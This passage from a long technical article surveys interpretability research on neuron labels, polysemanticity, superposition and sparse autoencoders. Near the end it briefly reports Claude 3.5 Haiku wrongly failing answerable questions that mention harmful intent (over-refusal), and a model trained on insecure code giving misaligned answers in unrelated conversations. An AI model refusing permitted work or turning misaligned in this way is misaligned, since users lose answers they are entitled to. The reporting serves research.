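The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence against labelling neurons. First, it measured selectivity for classes such as "cat", not features such as "fur". A perfect fur detector would be active for dozens of kinds of animal and get a low score. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features. Second, neurons may be redundant. If ten neurons all detect cats, deleting one will change little, just as Lettvin's Portnoy would not have noticed losing one of his 18,000 mother cells.

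Later studies complicated the result. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting a single neuron can substantially reduce accuracy on particular classes, though gains on other classes can hide the loss in overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes the conflicting findings to the method, because deleting neurons from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed selective neurons to learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) suggests that networks may need them, since selective neurons appeared in the first passes through the training data and deleting them at that stage did more damage than deleting them later.

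### Cats, cars and the term "polysemantic"

Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described hidden neurons that responded to a variety of concepts, including one whose synthetic image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

*Zoom In* is one of the strongest defences of studying neurons. After thousands of hours studying them, Olah's team believed that the typical neuron was understandable, though they acknowledged that the research community was divided. They defined features as directions, but said that it was often most helpful to talk about individual neurons. Polysemantic neurons threatened the team's goal of reading a network's algorithms from its weights. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight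 between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting some shared property that people overlook. AISafety.info, an educational website about risks from AI, explains how to check. If the neuron detected sleekness, for example, a varied set of images synthesised to activate it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Researchers who ran experiments of this kind found only cats and cars.

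A neuron is called polysemantic if it responds to several features that appear unrelated. The term describes this observation but does not explain it. Superposition is one explanation, but as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, neurons can also become polysemantic when the feature directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. Whether features appear unrelated also depends on what the observer knows, so someone who had never heard of mammals might well describe a neuron that responds to bats and whales as polysemantic.

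### Labels that change with the dataset

Anyone who looked at enough images could see that the cat and car neuron had several meanings. But Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron can appear to have a single clear meaning that disappears when the researcher changes the dataset. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people handling things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

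The team then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, or a random selection. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent for random directions, and only 14 per cent for random selections. So the patterns were real, but neurons were no more likely to have one than random directions. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

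Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of BERT's activation space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten that lie furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours lies furthest along the direction in each. Similar clustering may explain why Szegedy's random directions looked meaningful.

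Some directions kept part of their meaning across datasets. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a given neuron's activation in roughly a quarter of cases. In 7.4 per cent of cases, the pattern held in both the novels and one of the sets of Wikipedia passages.

The BERT result is weaker evidence against neurons than it first appears, because the "neurons" studied are coordinates of the last layer's output vector, not hidden neurons of an MLP block. There was little reason to expect those coordinates to be special. The warning about datasets applies more broadly, to any label for a neuron or direction that is based on the top inputs from a single source.

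### Automatic labels for 307,200 neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They recorded each neuron's activation for every token in many short texts, and GPT-4 proposed an explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the activations. Explanations scored higher, up to a maximum of 1, the closer the predictions were to the real activations. A vague or mistaken label should therefore score badly, however convincing it sounds.

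Most labels scored badly. Of the 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the team found most of these neurons uninteresting. Only 5,203 (1.7 per cent) had an explanation that accounted for more than about half of the variation in activation. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers.

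A neuron can score poorly for reasons other than polysemanticity, so the results don't show that 98 per cent of the neurons are polysemantic. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and many of its labels were too broad, although human explanations also scored poorly. Bills and colleagues add that a neuron might represent a single concept for which people have no word, or behave in a way too complicated for a short description. A high score shows that the label predicts the neuron's activations on text like the text in the test, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's output.

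Still, these figures give much weaker support for interpreting single neurons than the CLIP result, where 38 of 50 neurons were interpretable. The comparison is rough because people judged the CLIP neurons by looking at what activated them most, without having to predict activations from the labels. Neurons in image models may also be easier to label than those in language models.

### Neurons in current research

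Most researchers who look for features no longer assume that each one has its own neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to neurons, and cites neuroscientists' work on neural populations as support. A 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues sorts methods for recovering features into four families, from probes for a named feature to ways of splitting up a network's weights. None of the four treats the network's own neurons as the features.

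Researchers still study individual neurons, partly because neurons are components of the network itself, whereas a feature direction has to be estimated and the estimate may be wrong. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the combined effect of several attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, as a weighted summary of the surrounding text. It uses this approximation to identify first-layer neurons that respond to context. The search starts from how a neuron gets its input, so it does not rely only on collecting the texts that activate the neuron most.

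Other neurons are easier to understand by their effect on the model's output. Researchers have found neurons in GPT-2, Gemma 2B, LLaMA 2 and other language models that change how confident a prediction is while hardly affecting which token the model predicts. Someone who studied only the texts that activate such a neuron could easily miss what it does.

Another response is to change the network so that its neurons are easier to label. Olah and colleagues hoped in 2020 that training might prevent polysemantic neurons from forming, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which defends the study of single neurons, called this an open problem. Some evidence suggests that a network's design matters. Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, among other changes, and found many more concept detectors at nearly the same accuracy,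 although widening it further added few new concepts. Batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, reduced the number of detectors. In language models, Bills and colleagues got better explanation scores by training with different activation functions.

People still label neurons, both by hand and with newer models. In 2026 the website Neuronpedia has a page for neuron 387 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, where visitors can ask a Claude model for a new explanation. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the neuron as responding to numbers in sports scores or statistics. One user's label covers sports scores, team names and the phrase "is a". Two other labels are "Number that is smaller than the previous one" and "Phrases saying what something is". None of the four labels has a score.

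## Superposition and feature directions

Most researchers who gave up on labelling neurons moved their labels to feature directions, the directions in activation space along which a network represents the strength of a feature. The standard model treats an activation vector h as a weighted sum of these directions:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The vector f lists how strongly each of n features is present in the input, and each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. If a passage is in French and mentions a dog, h contains the French direction and the dog direction, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

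A layer with m neurons has room for at most m directions at right angles to each other. If there are no more than m features, projecting h onto one feature's direction can recover that feature alone. With more features, some directions can't be at right angles, so a projection onto one of them also includes part of the others, which researchers call interference. Superposition lets a network represent more features, but with some interference.

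People often conflate three claims about superposition: that it exists in toy models, that it occurs in large models, and that present tools recover the right features. The evidence is very strong for toy models and decent but mostly indirect for large models. The tools have a mixed record.

All three claims assume that features are directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Famous evidence for it comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a vision network. They added its activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum closely resembled its activations for a picture of both.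 Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that networks represent some features linearly, which is all that superposition requires, from the strong claim that they represent all features this way.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) finds a problem with each. If any function of the input is a feature, "cat or car" counts as much as "cat". If features are properties that people can interpret, the definition excludes concepts people don't yet have. Elhage's team preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, but this explains what is in one network by what is in another. Braun's team would define features as the properties of the input that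 activate particular mechanisms in the network's weights.

### Two features in one dimension

To find out whether networks really use superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew what the features were. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress n features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them:

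f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Multiplying f by W gives the compressed vector h. Multiplying h by Wᵀ projects it onto each feature's direction, and b is a bias. Training reduced the squared difference between f and f′, giving more weight to features the team designated as important.

In the smallest case, a network has one dimension for two features. It can represent one and ignore the other, or it can give them opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, as long as they are not both active. If both features are 1, h is 0, and the network's output is the same as if neither were present.

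Shi and colleagues calculate how well this works if each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The readouts are wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Dividing this error by the feature's variance, p(1 − p), gives the share of the variance that the readout fails to explain. The share it does explain is

R² = 1 − p / (1 − p)

If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, the nonlinear readout explains about 95 per cent of the variance. A linear decoder explains at most half, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature, and scaling h or adding a constant can't separate the two. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

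Sharing the dimension gives a total expected error of 2p². A network that stores f₁ perfectly and always outputs 0 for f₂ has an expected error of p, so sharing is better when p is below one half. If the network instead outputs the average value of f₂, sharing is better only when p is below one third.

### Five features in two dimensions

Three features fit in two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red of (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon of (1, 2/3, 2/3) end up at the same point. If each colour contains at most two of the three, every point stands for exactly one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

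Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was active 5 per cent of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. Each direction has two neighbours 72 degrees away, with an overlap of 0.31, and two others 144 degrees away, with an overlap of −0.81.

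If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the projections onto the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones. The bias also reduces the output for feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. In the trained networks, longer directions offset this reduction. The table shows the outputs with this bias and directions of length one.

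| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reconstructs two neighbouring features well when both are active. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, it instead outputs feature 2, whose direction lies between theirs. People make a similar mistake when they see a mixture of red and green light as yellow.

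### Why sparsity makes sharing pay

Sharing dimensions is worthwhile if features are rarely active together. When each of five independent features is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active together on about 2 per cent of inputs. When each is active half the time, this rises to 81 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues saw the effect of sparsity in networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first by putting them in opposite pairs. A purely linear network never represented more than five, however sparse the features were. It cannot remove interference, so the harm from storing an extra feature always outweighs the benefit. With a ReLU, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active.

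In a model with two features and one dimension, a small change in sparsity or importance could abruptly move a feature from being ignored to sharing the dimension. Elhage's team thought there was a good chance the tidy shapes were partly specific to their toy model, and said it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

In principle, superposition lets a network represent many more features than it has dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reading many active features at once is harder than fitting their directions in. For n features in m dimensions, where each feature is either on or off and the directions are well spread, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a ReLU readout can identify the active features with high probability if the average number active is at most of the order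 of m / log n. A guarantee that covers every possible combination of active features holds only up to the order of √m. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are roughly 720 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

### Can networks learn to compute in superposition?

A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. Three papers differ on whether one small network learned to compute more functions than it had neurons.

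Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input. Each neuron contributed to several functions, and the network's error was lower than if it had used one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignored the rest. The team called this "compressed computation" and suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, but their experiments didn't settle the matter.

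Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. The network spread its 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions along fixed random directions, and a separate connection carried them straight to the output. Because the random directions overlapped slightly, a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had to learn

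y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where Mx corrects for the leakage. When the team set M to zero, the network did no better than the simple solution. A network trained with leakage also lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point. The network was apparently gaining from the correction term rather than from computing all 100 functions, although the team could not fully explain how.

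Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the leakage and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Under squared error, one error of 1 counts the same as four errors of 0.5. Under the fourth power, the single error still counts as 1, but the four smaller ones add up to only 0.25. This favours spreading the error across all the functions over ignoring half of them.

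The resulting network computed all 100 functions about equally well. The best solution without superposition had a loss about 26 times as high. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve functions. When the team moved the activity produced by one function onto another function's neurons, the output switched to the other function in every case they tested.

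Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so part of this dispute is researchers checking their own work. Together the papers are good evidence that a small network can learn to compute in superposition, but training with ordinary squared error did not produce this on this task. Language models are trained on yet another measure of error, so it is unclear which case they resemble.

### Superposition in large models

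The simplest argument that large models use superposition comes from counting. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream. If it represents more than 2,304 features linearly, some of their directions must overlap. A model that can write about most subjects on the internet very probably represents more features than that. But the argument doesn't show how many features there are, or how accurately later layers can read them.

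More direct evidence is scarcer. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and colleagues. Individual neurons that responded to one compound word also responded to unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons' activities identified the word almost perfectly. Superposition would predict this result. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons, and the neurons may have been responding to several finer features that occur together in that word.

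Another group used a toy model to predict that a network's loss would fall in proportion to 1/m as its width m grows. In open language models, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. But the analysis treated each token as a feature and examined only the models' last step, which converts activations into token predictions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also cites evidence that large language models correct errors in specific features, a mechanism that one theory of computation in superposition relies on.

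Superposition may not occur everywhere. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a transformer that forecasts time series. Looking for more directions than dimensions brought almost no benefit at the one site examined, and its author concluded that competitive forecasting did not require superposition there.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which have found millions of interpretable directions in models with only thousands of dimensions. This supports superposition only if the models use those directions.

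### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can read a toy model's feature directions from W, but for a language model they have only the activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that estimates the directions from a large collection of these vectors.

1. It converts each activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Uh + b). Researchers call these numbers latents rather than features, because they may not match the features of the model.
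2. It keeps only a few latents active. Early versions penalised the sum of the latents. A later design called TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest and sets the others to zero.
3. It rebuilds the activation vector as ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and c is a constant. The columns together are the dictionary.
4. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the reconstruction accurate and the latents sparse. In the early version, it minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). A larger λ makes the latents sparser and the reconstruction less accurate.

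In the colour example, equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel out, so 2 units of red give the same activation as 3 units of red plus 1 each of green and blue. Both reconstructions are exact, but the latents add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour pure red.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small transformer and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever became active. Some latents responded to deception, power-seeking or security flaws in code, and setting one of these to a chosen value changed the model's output in the way the latent's label suggested.

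These reports did much to popularize sparse autoencoders, and OpenAI and Google soon trained large dictionaries of their own. But Shi and colleagues point out that the examples from Claude were selected successes and that Templeton's team adjusted the strength of each intervention by hand. The team also expected the model to have orders of magnitude more features than its dictionaries captured.

### What the dictionaries get wrong

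A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. This may mean that the larger dictionary captures finer distinctions in the model, but splitting can also happen when there are none. Makelov and colleagues considered artificial data with only two underlying features. A random dictionary with 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best possible dictionary with two.

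Sparsity can also lead to feature absorption. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "the word *short*" have directions at right angles. A dictionary that matches these features needs two active latents to represent *short*, whose values add up to 2. If the latent for *short* instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activation alone with a value of 1.4. The "starts with S" latent then does not activate on *short*. Chanin and colleagues found this exception in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Someone who labelled the "starts with S" latent from the inputs that most activated it would see only words starting with S and would have no reason to suspect that some were missing.

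Both problems can occur without superposition, as in this example, where the two directions don't overlap. They arise because training rewards sparsity, and changes to the training can reduce them. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained so that smaller parts of the dictionary can rebuild the activation on their own, cut measured absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in tests on first letters, but they explained two percentage points less of the variance.

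A dictionary can also change when researchers retrain it from a different random start, and how much it changes depends on the method. In one comparison of two small dictionaries, 94 per cent of the latents in one had a similar direction in the other. Dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's final output overlapped much less. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they occupied similar regions of activation space each time. Training may therefore find the right region but divide it differently in each run.

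Dictionaries also leave part of the activation unexplained. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. For Gemma 2 9B, a curve fitted to dictionaries of increasing size levels off with about 19 per cent unexplained, but that figure is an extrapolation beyond the sizes the researchers trained.

The size of the part that a reconstruction misses is a poor guide to its importance. In a 2026 study, one component of the activations for a concept accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of their variance. Swapping it for the same component of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the activations instead did so in only 5 per cent.

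Some features may need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as points on a circle in two dimensions. Replacing a point on the circle changed two models' answers to questions about dates. Others have shown that a dozen correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle when compressed into fewer dimensions, so the interpretation is not settled.

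A dictionary of single directions is poorly suited to representing a curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries cover curves with many overlapping latents, each active for a limited range of values, such as a particular decade. These latents are much like the orientation-tuned neurons in V1. A label for any one latent therefore describes only a small part of the curve.

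### Simple baselines and near-random dictionaries

On several practical tasks, simpler methods match or beat sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept while staying fluent and following instructions. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, a direction computed by comparing average activations scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Part of the problem was choosing the right latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select latents and came close to the benchmark's finetuning reference, but scored below prompting.

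Kantamneni and colleagues tested situations in which a good list of features ought to help a classifier, such as when training examples are scarce or some are mislabeled. Classifiers built on latents won on some datasets, but ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average in every situation.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned whether the usual scores show that a dictionary has learned meaningful directions. They gave the latents random directions and, during training, required each to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. They also tried freezing parts of the autoencoder completely. The paper's headline scores for its restricted dictionaries are close to those for normal ones:

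- 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a written description of a latent predicts when it is active
- 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single latent
- 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output while leaving others alone.

High scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features. But latents that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions could still learn a lot. Such a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

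Freezing the directions completely is a stricter test, and its results were more mixed. In one comparison, dictionaries with frozen directions matched normal ones at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70. But in another design, they explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for normal dictionaries, and scored around 0.6 at changing facts, compared with 0.73.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders can recover features known in advance, using 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and it recovered 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. An autoencoder can evidently explain most of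 the variance with a dictionary that is mostly wrong, although the design makes a large difference.

The paper presents these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders. Tests with a known answer support that reading. In a model trained on lists of chess moves, researchers can compare the latents with the actual board. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while dictionaries fitted to a model with random weights scored 0.01. The best dictionaries had therefore found real information about the board, but linear probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries had missed some of it.

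### What has held up

Many of the comparisons unfavourable to sparse autoencoders involve concepts that the researchers named in advance. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a chosen concept, while researchers can use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to find candidate features that nobody thought to test. This is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders, but Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons they review do not measure this benefit.

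Klindt and colleagues offer a theoretical defence, arguing that networks trained to classify recover the variables behind their data up to a linear transformation, and that methods that look for sparse combinations can then separate those variables. However, the theorem behind the first step assumes there are as many dimensions as variables, which excludes superposition. Their evidence from human judgements is more persuasive. In one study of word embeddings, people correctly picked out the word that didn't belong in a group 57 per cent of the time when the groups came from the original axes, and 71 per cent of the time when they came from sparse ones.

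The most convincing practical use so far is removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from text, using examples in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read descriptions of the 67 latents that influenced its decisions in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24 to 76 per cent. Switching off the same number of random latents had no effect. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose less, from 18 to 50 per cent, and a classifier based on 20 hand-picked keywords reached 87 per cent.

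Single latents can also have large effects in modern assistants. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions in a test correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48 per cent when the questions included a harmful intention. Suppressing one latent associated with refusal raised accuracy back to 93 per cent. Anthropic's preliminary report gives no measurements of what else the intervention changed.

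The overlap between feature directions may help predict a model's behaviour. Training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) proposed that this happens because strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the half of the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing examples at random, and about as well as having a language model choose which to remove.

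Other researchers look for meaningful units in the weights instead of the activations. Braun and colleagues split a network's weights into components, aiming to use as few of them as possible for each input. In their 50-neuron network, they found a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also contributed to a second function. Researchers have so far demonstrated such methods only on models much smaller than those they study with sparse autoencoders.

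## How mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition differ

Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity describe how single neurons respond, while superposition is a claim about how many features a whole layer holds. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives "mixed selectivity" as the neuroscientists' usual name for polysemanticity. A researcher can find a polysemantic neuron by looking at what activates it, but finding superposition requires counting the layer's features, which nobody can do reliably in a large model.

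| | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Polysemanticity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Variables that affect one neuron | Apparently unrelated features that activate one neuron | Features in a layer, compared with its dimensions |
| Who chooses the variables | The experimenter, in advance | Whoever inspects the neuron's inputs | Supposedly the network; researchers have to estimate them |
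| Are they sparse? | No, each has a value on every trial | Often, but not by definition | Usually, or interference would be too costly |
| Benefit | A linear readout can draw more distinctions | None is part of the definition | More features fit in the same layer |
| Cost | Poorer generalisation, more sensitivity to noise | Neurons are harder to label | Interference between features |

A cell can have mixed selectivity without counting as polysemantic, because experimenters and interpretability researchers may describe its response using different variables. Suppose a cell in a mouse fires for a strawberry only when another mouse's breath smells of banana. An experimenter who varies fruit and smell would say the cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity. An interpretability researcher who saw the same behaviour in an artificial neuron might label it "strawberry that doesn't match the smell" and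 count that as one meaning. The neuron that responds to cats and cars is a clearer case of both, because its response depends on two things that vary independently and have nothing obvious in common.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron can appear to respond to unrelated concepts because the inputs that activate it share a word. A neuron that responds to river banks and savings banks may be responding only to the word "bank", and a measure that counts concepts would then overstate its polysemanticity.

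### Spreading out and squeezing in

Nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions per variable, while superposition decreases it. In the mouse and fruit example, one nonlinear cell spread two variables over three dimensions, which let a linear readout make all 16 yes-or-no sortings instead of 14.

Superposition can reduce the number of ways a linear readout can sort features into two groups. If there are five features, exactly one of which is active at a time, and each has its own neuron, the readout can sort them in all 32 possible ways. If they share two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon, the readout can only separate a run of adjacent corners from the rest, which allows 22 sortings. It can still pick out any single feature, but it cannot separate features 1 and 3 from the others, because they are not adjacent.

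A network may need both nonlinear mixing and superposition. Klindt and colleagues point out that if a network represents a scene by adding up its features, it can't tell some scenes apart. A blue triangle and a red square give blue + triangle + red + square, which is the same sum as for a red triangle and a blue square. The network can distinguish the two scenes if it combines colour and shape nonlinearly for each object before adding the objects together. This makes "blue triangle" a feature in its own right. There are many such combinations and few occur in any one scene, so they are good candidates for superposition, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

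### Two neurons and two variables

Neurons can have mixed responses without superposition. Suppose one neuron computes x + y and another computes x − y, so both respond to both variables. If x is how strongly a text resembles French and y is how much it is about dogs, most people would call both neurons polysemantic.

Yet the example has only two features in two dimensions. Increasing x by one changes the activity pattern by (1, 1), and increasing y by one changes it by (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the features don't interfere. Half the sum of the two activities is exactly x, and half the difference is exactly y. Shi and colleagues get the same arrangement by rotating two single-neuron features through 45 degrees.

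A network might have good reason to use such neurons. For example, it can multiply two numbers by squaring their sum and their difference, because

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. If x and y are the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture, the same neurons are purely selective for overall brightness and for the contrast between the halves.

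Superposition implies some mixed responses, but not necessarily polysemanticity or nonlinear mixing. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to several features. Those features may be related, though, and a neuron that responds only to three breeds of terrier would hardly count as polysemantic. In the standard model of superposition, the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, so each neuron mixes features linearly. The high dimensionality in the 2013 monkey recordings depended on nonlinear mixing, which such a sum cannot produce.

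### Polysemantic neurons by accident

The pair of neurons shows only that polysemanticity without superposition is possible. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that training can produce polysemanticity even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

Their network resembled the toy models of superposition, but training also penalized activity, which pushed each feature to concentrate on a single neuron. The initial weights were random, and the neuron that started with the strongest connection to a feature usually ended up representing it. With m neurons, the chance that two given features start with their strongest connections to the same neuron is 1/m.

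What happens next depends on the signs of the weights. If both features push the neuron's activity up, they interfere, and training drives one of them away. If one pushes it up and the other pushes it down, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and nothing in training separates them. For n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

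n² / 4m

With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Trained networks in this range of sizes roughly matched it. Adding neurons therefore makes accidental polysemanticity rarer but does not rule it out. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons' activity can produce it.

The accidents were more likely to persist because only one feature was ever active at a time in the training data. If two features that shared a neuron sometimes occurred together, they would cancel out, and training would favor separating them. Unrelated features seldom coincide in real text, but a large model is trained on so much text that they sometimes will.

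The result also shows that the word "superposition" is ambiguous. Two features that push one neuron in opposite directions overlap, so they would count as superposition under a definition that required only overlap. Shi and colleagues avoid the confusion by separately counting how many overlapping features a decoder can recover per dimension. In the accidental case, that number cannot exceed one, because there are at least as many neurons as features.

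Neurons can also become polysemantic because of how a network computes. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and worked out the computation from the signs of the weights. The networks computed each combination of inputs on a group of neurons, which the paper calls that combination's code. Different codes shared neurons, so some neurons helped compute more than one combination.

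Suppose neurons A and B both detect "p and q", while B and C both detect "r and s". Each pair of neurons is the code for its feature. Each neuron adds up its inputs and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. If p and q are true, A and B become active. If p and r are true, B becomes active by mistake, but A and C stay inactive, so neither code is complete. B is polysemantic even though there are three neurons for only two features. This kind of sharing appeared in the trained weights far more often than chance would produce. As the formulas grew, the codes eventually could not fit without overlapping too much, and accuracy broke down.

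Adler and colleagues offer their theory as a new account of superposition, so it supports the claim that polysemanticity has other causes less directly than the experiment by Lecomte's team does. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The causes' relative contributions matter in practice because a different training method might prevent accidental polysemanticity, but if a layer has more features than dimensions, no choice of axes will give each feature its own neuron.

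### When mixing hides the separate stimuli

Neuroscientists argue for mixing because of what a readout can do with combinations of variables, but mixing looks much less attractive if the aim is to recover each variable separately. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2014) studied the case where an animal sees two objects at once. In several visual areas, a neuron's response to a pair of objects is close to a weighted average of its responses to each object alone.

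Their simplest model has two neurons and two stimuli:

r₁ = w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂ + noise

r₂ = (1 − w) s₁ + w s₂ + noise

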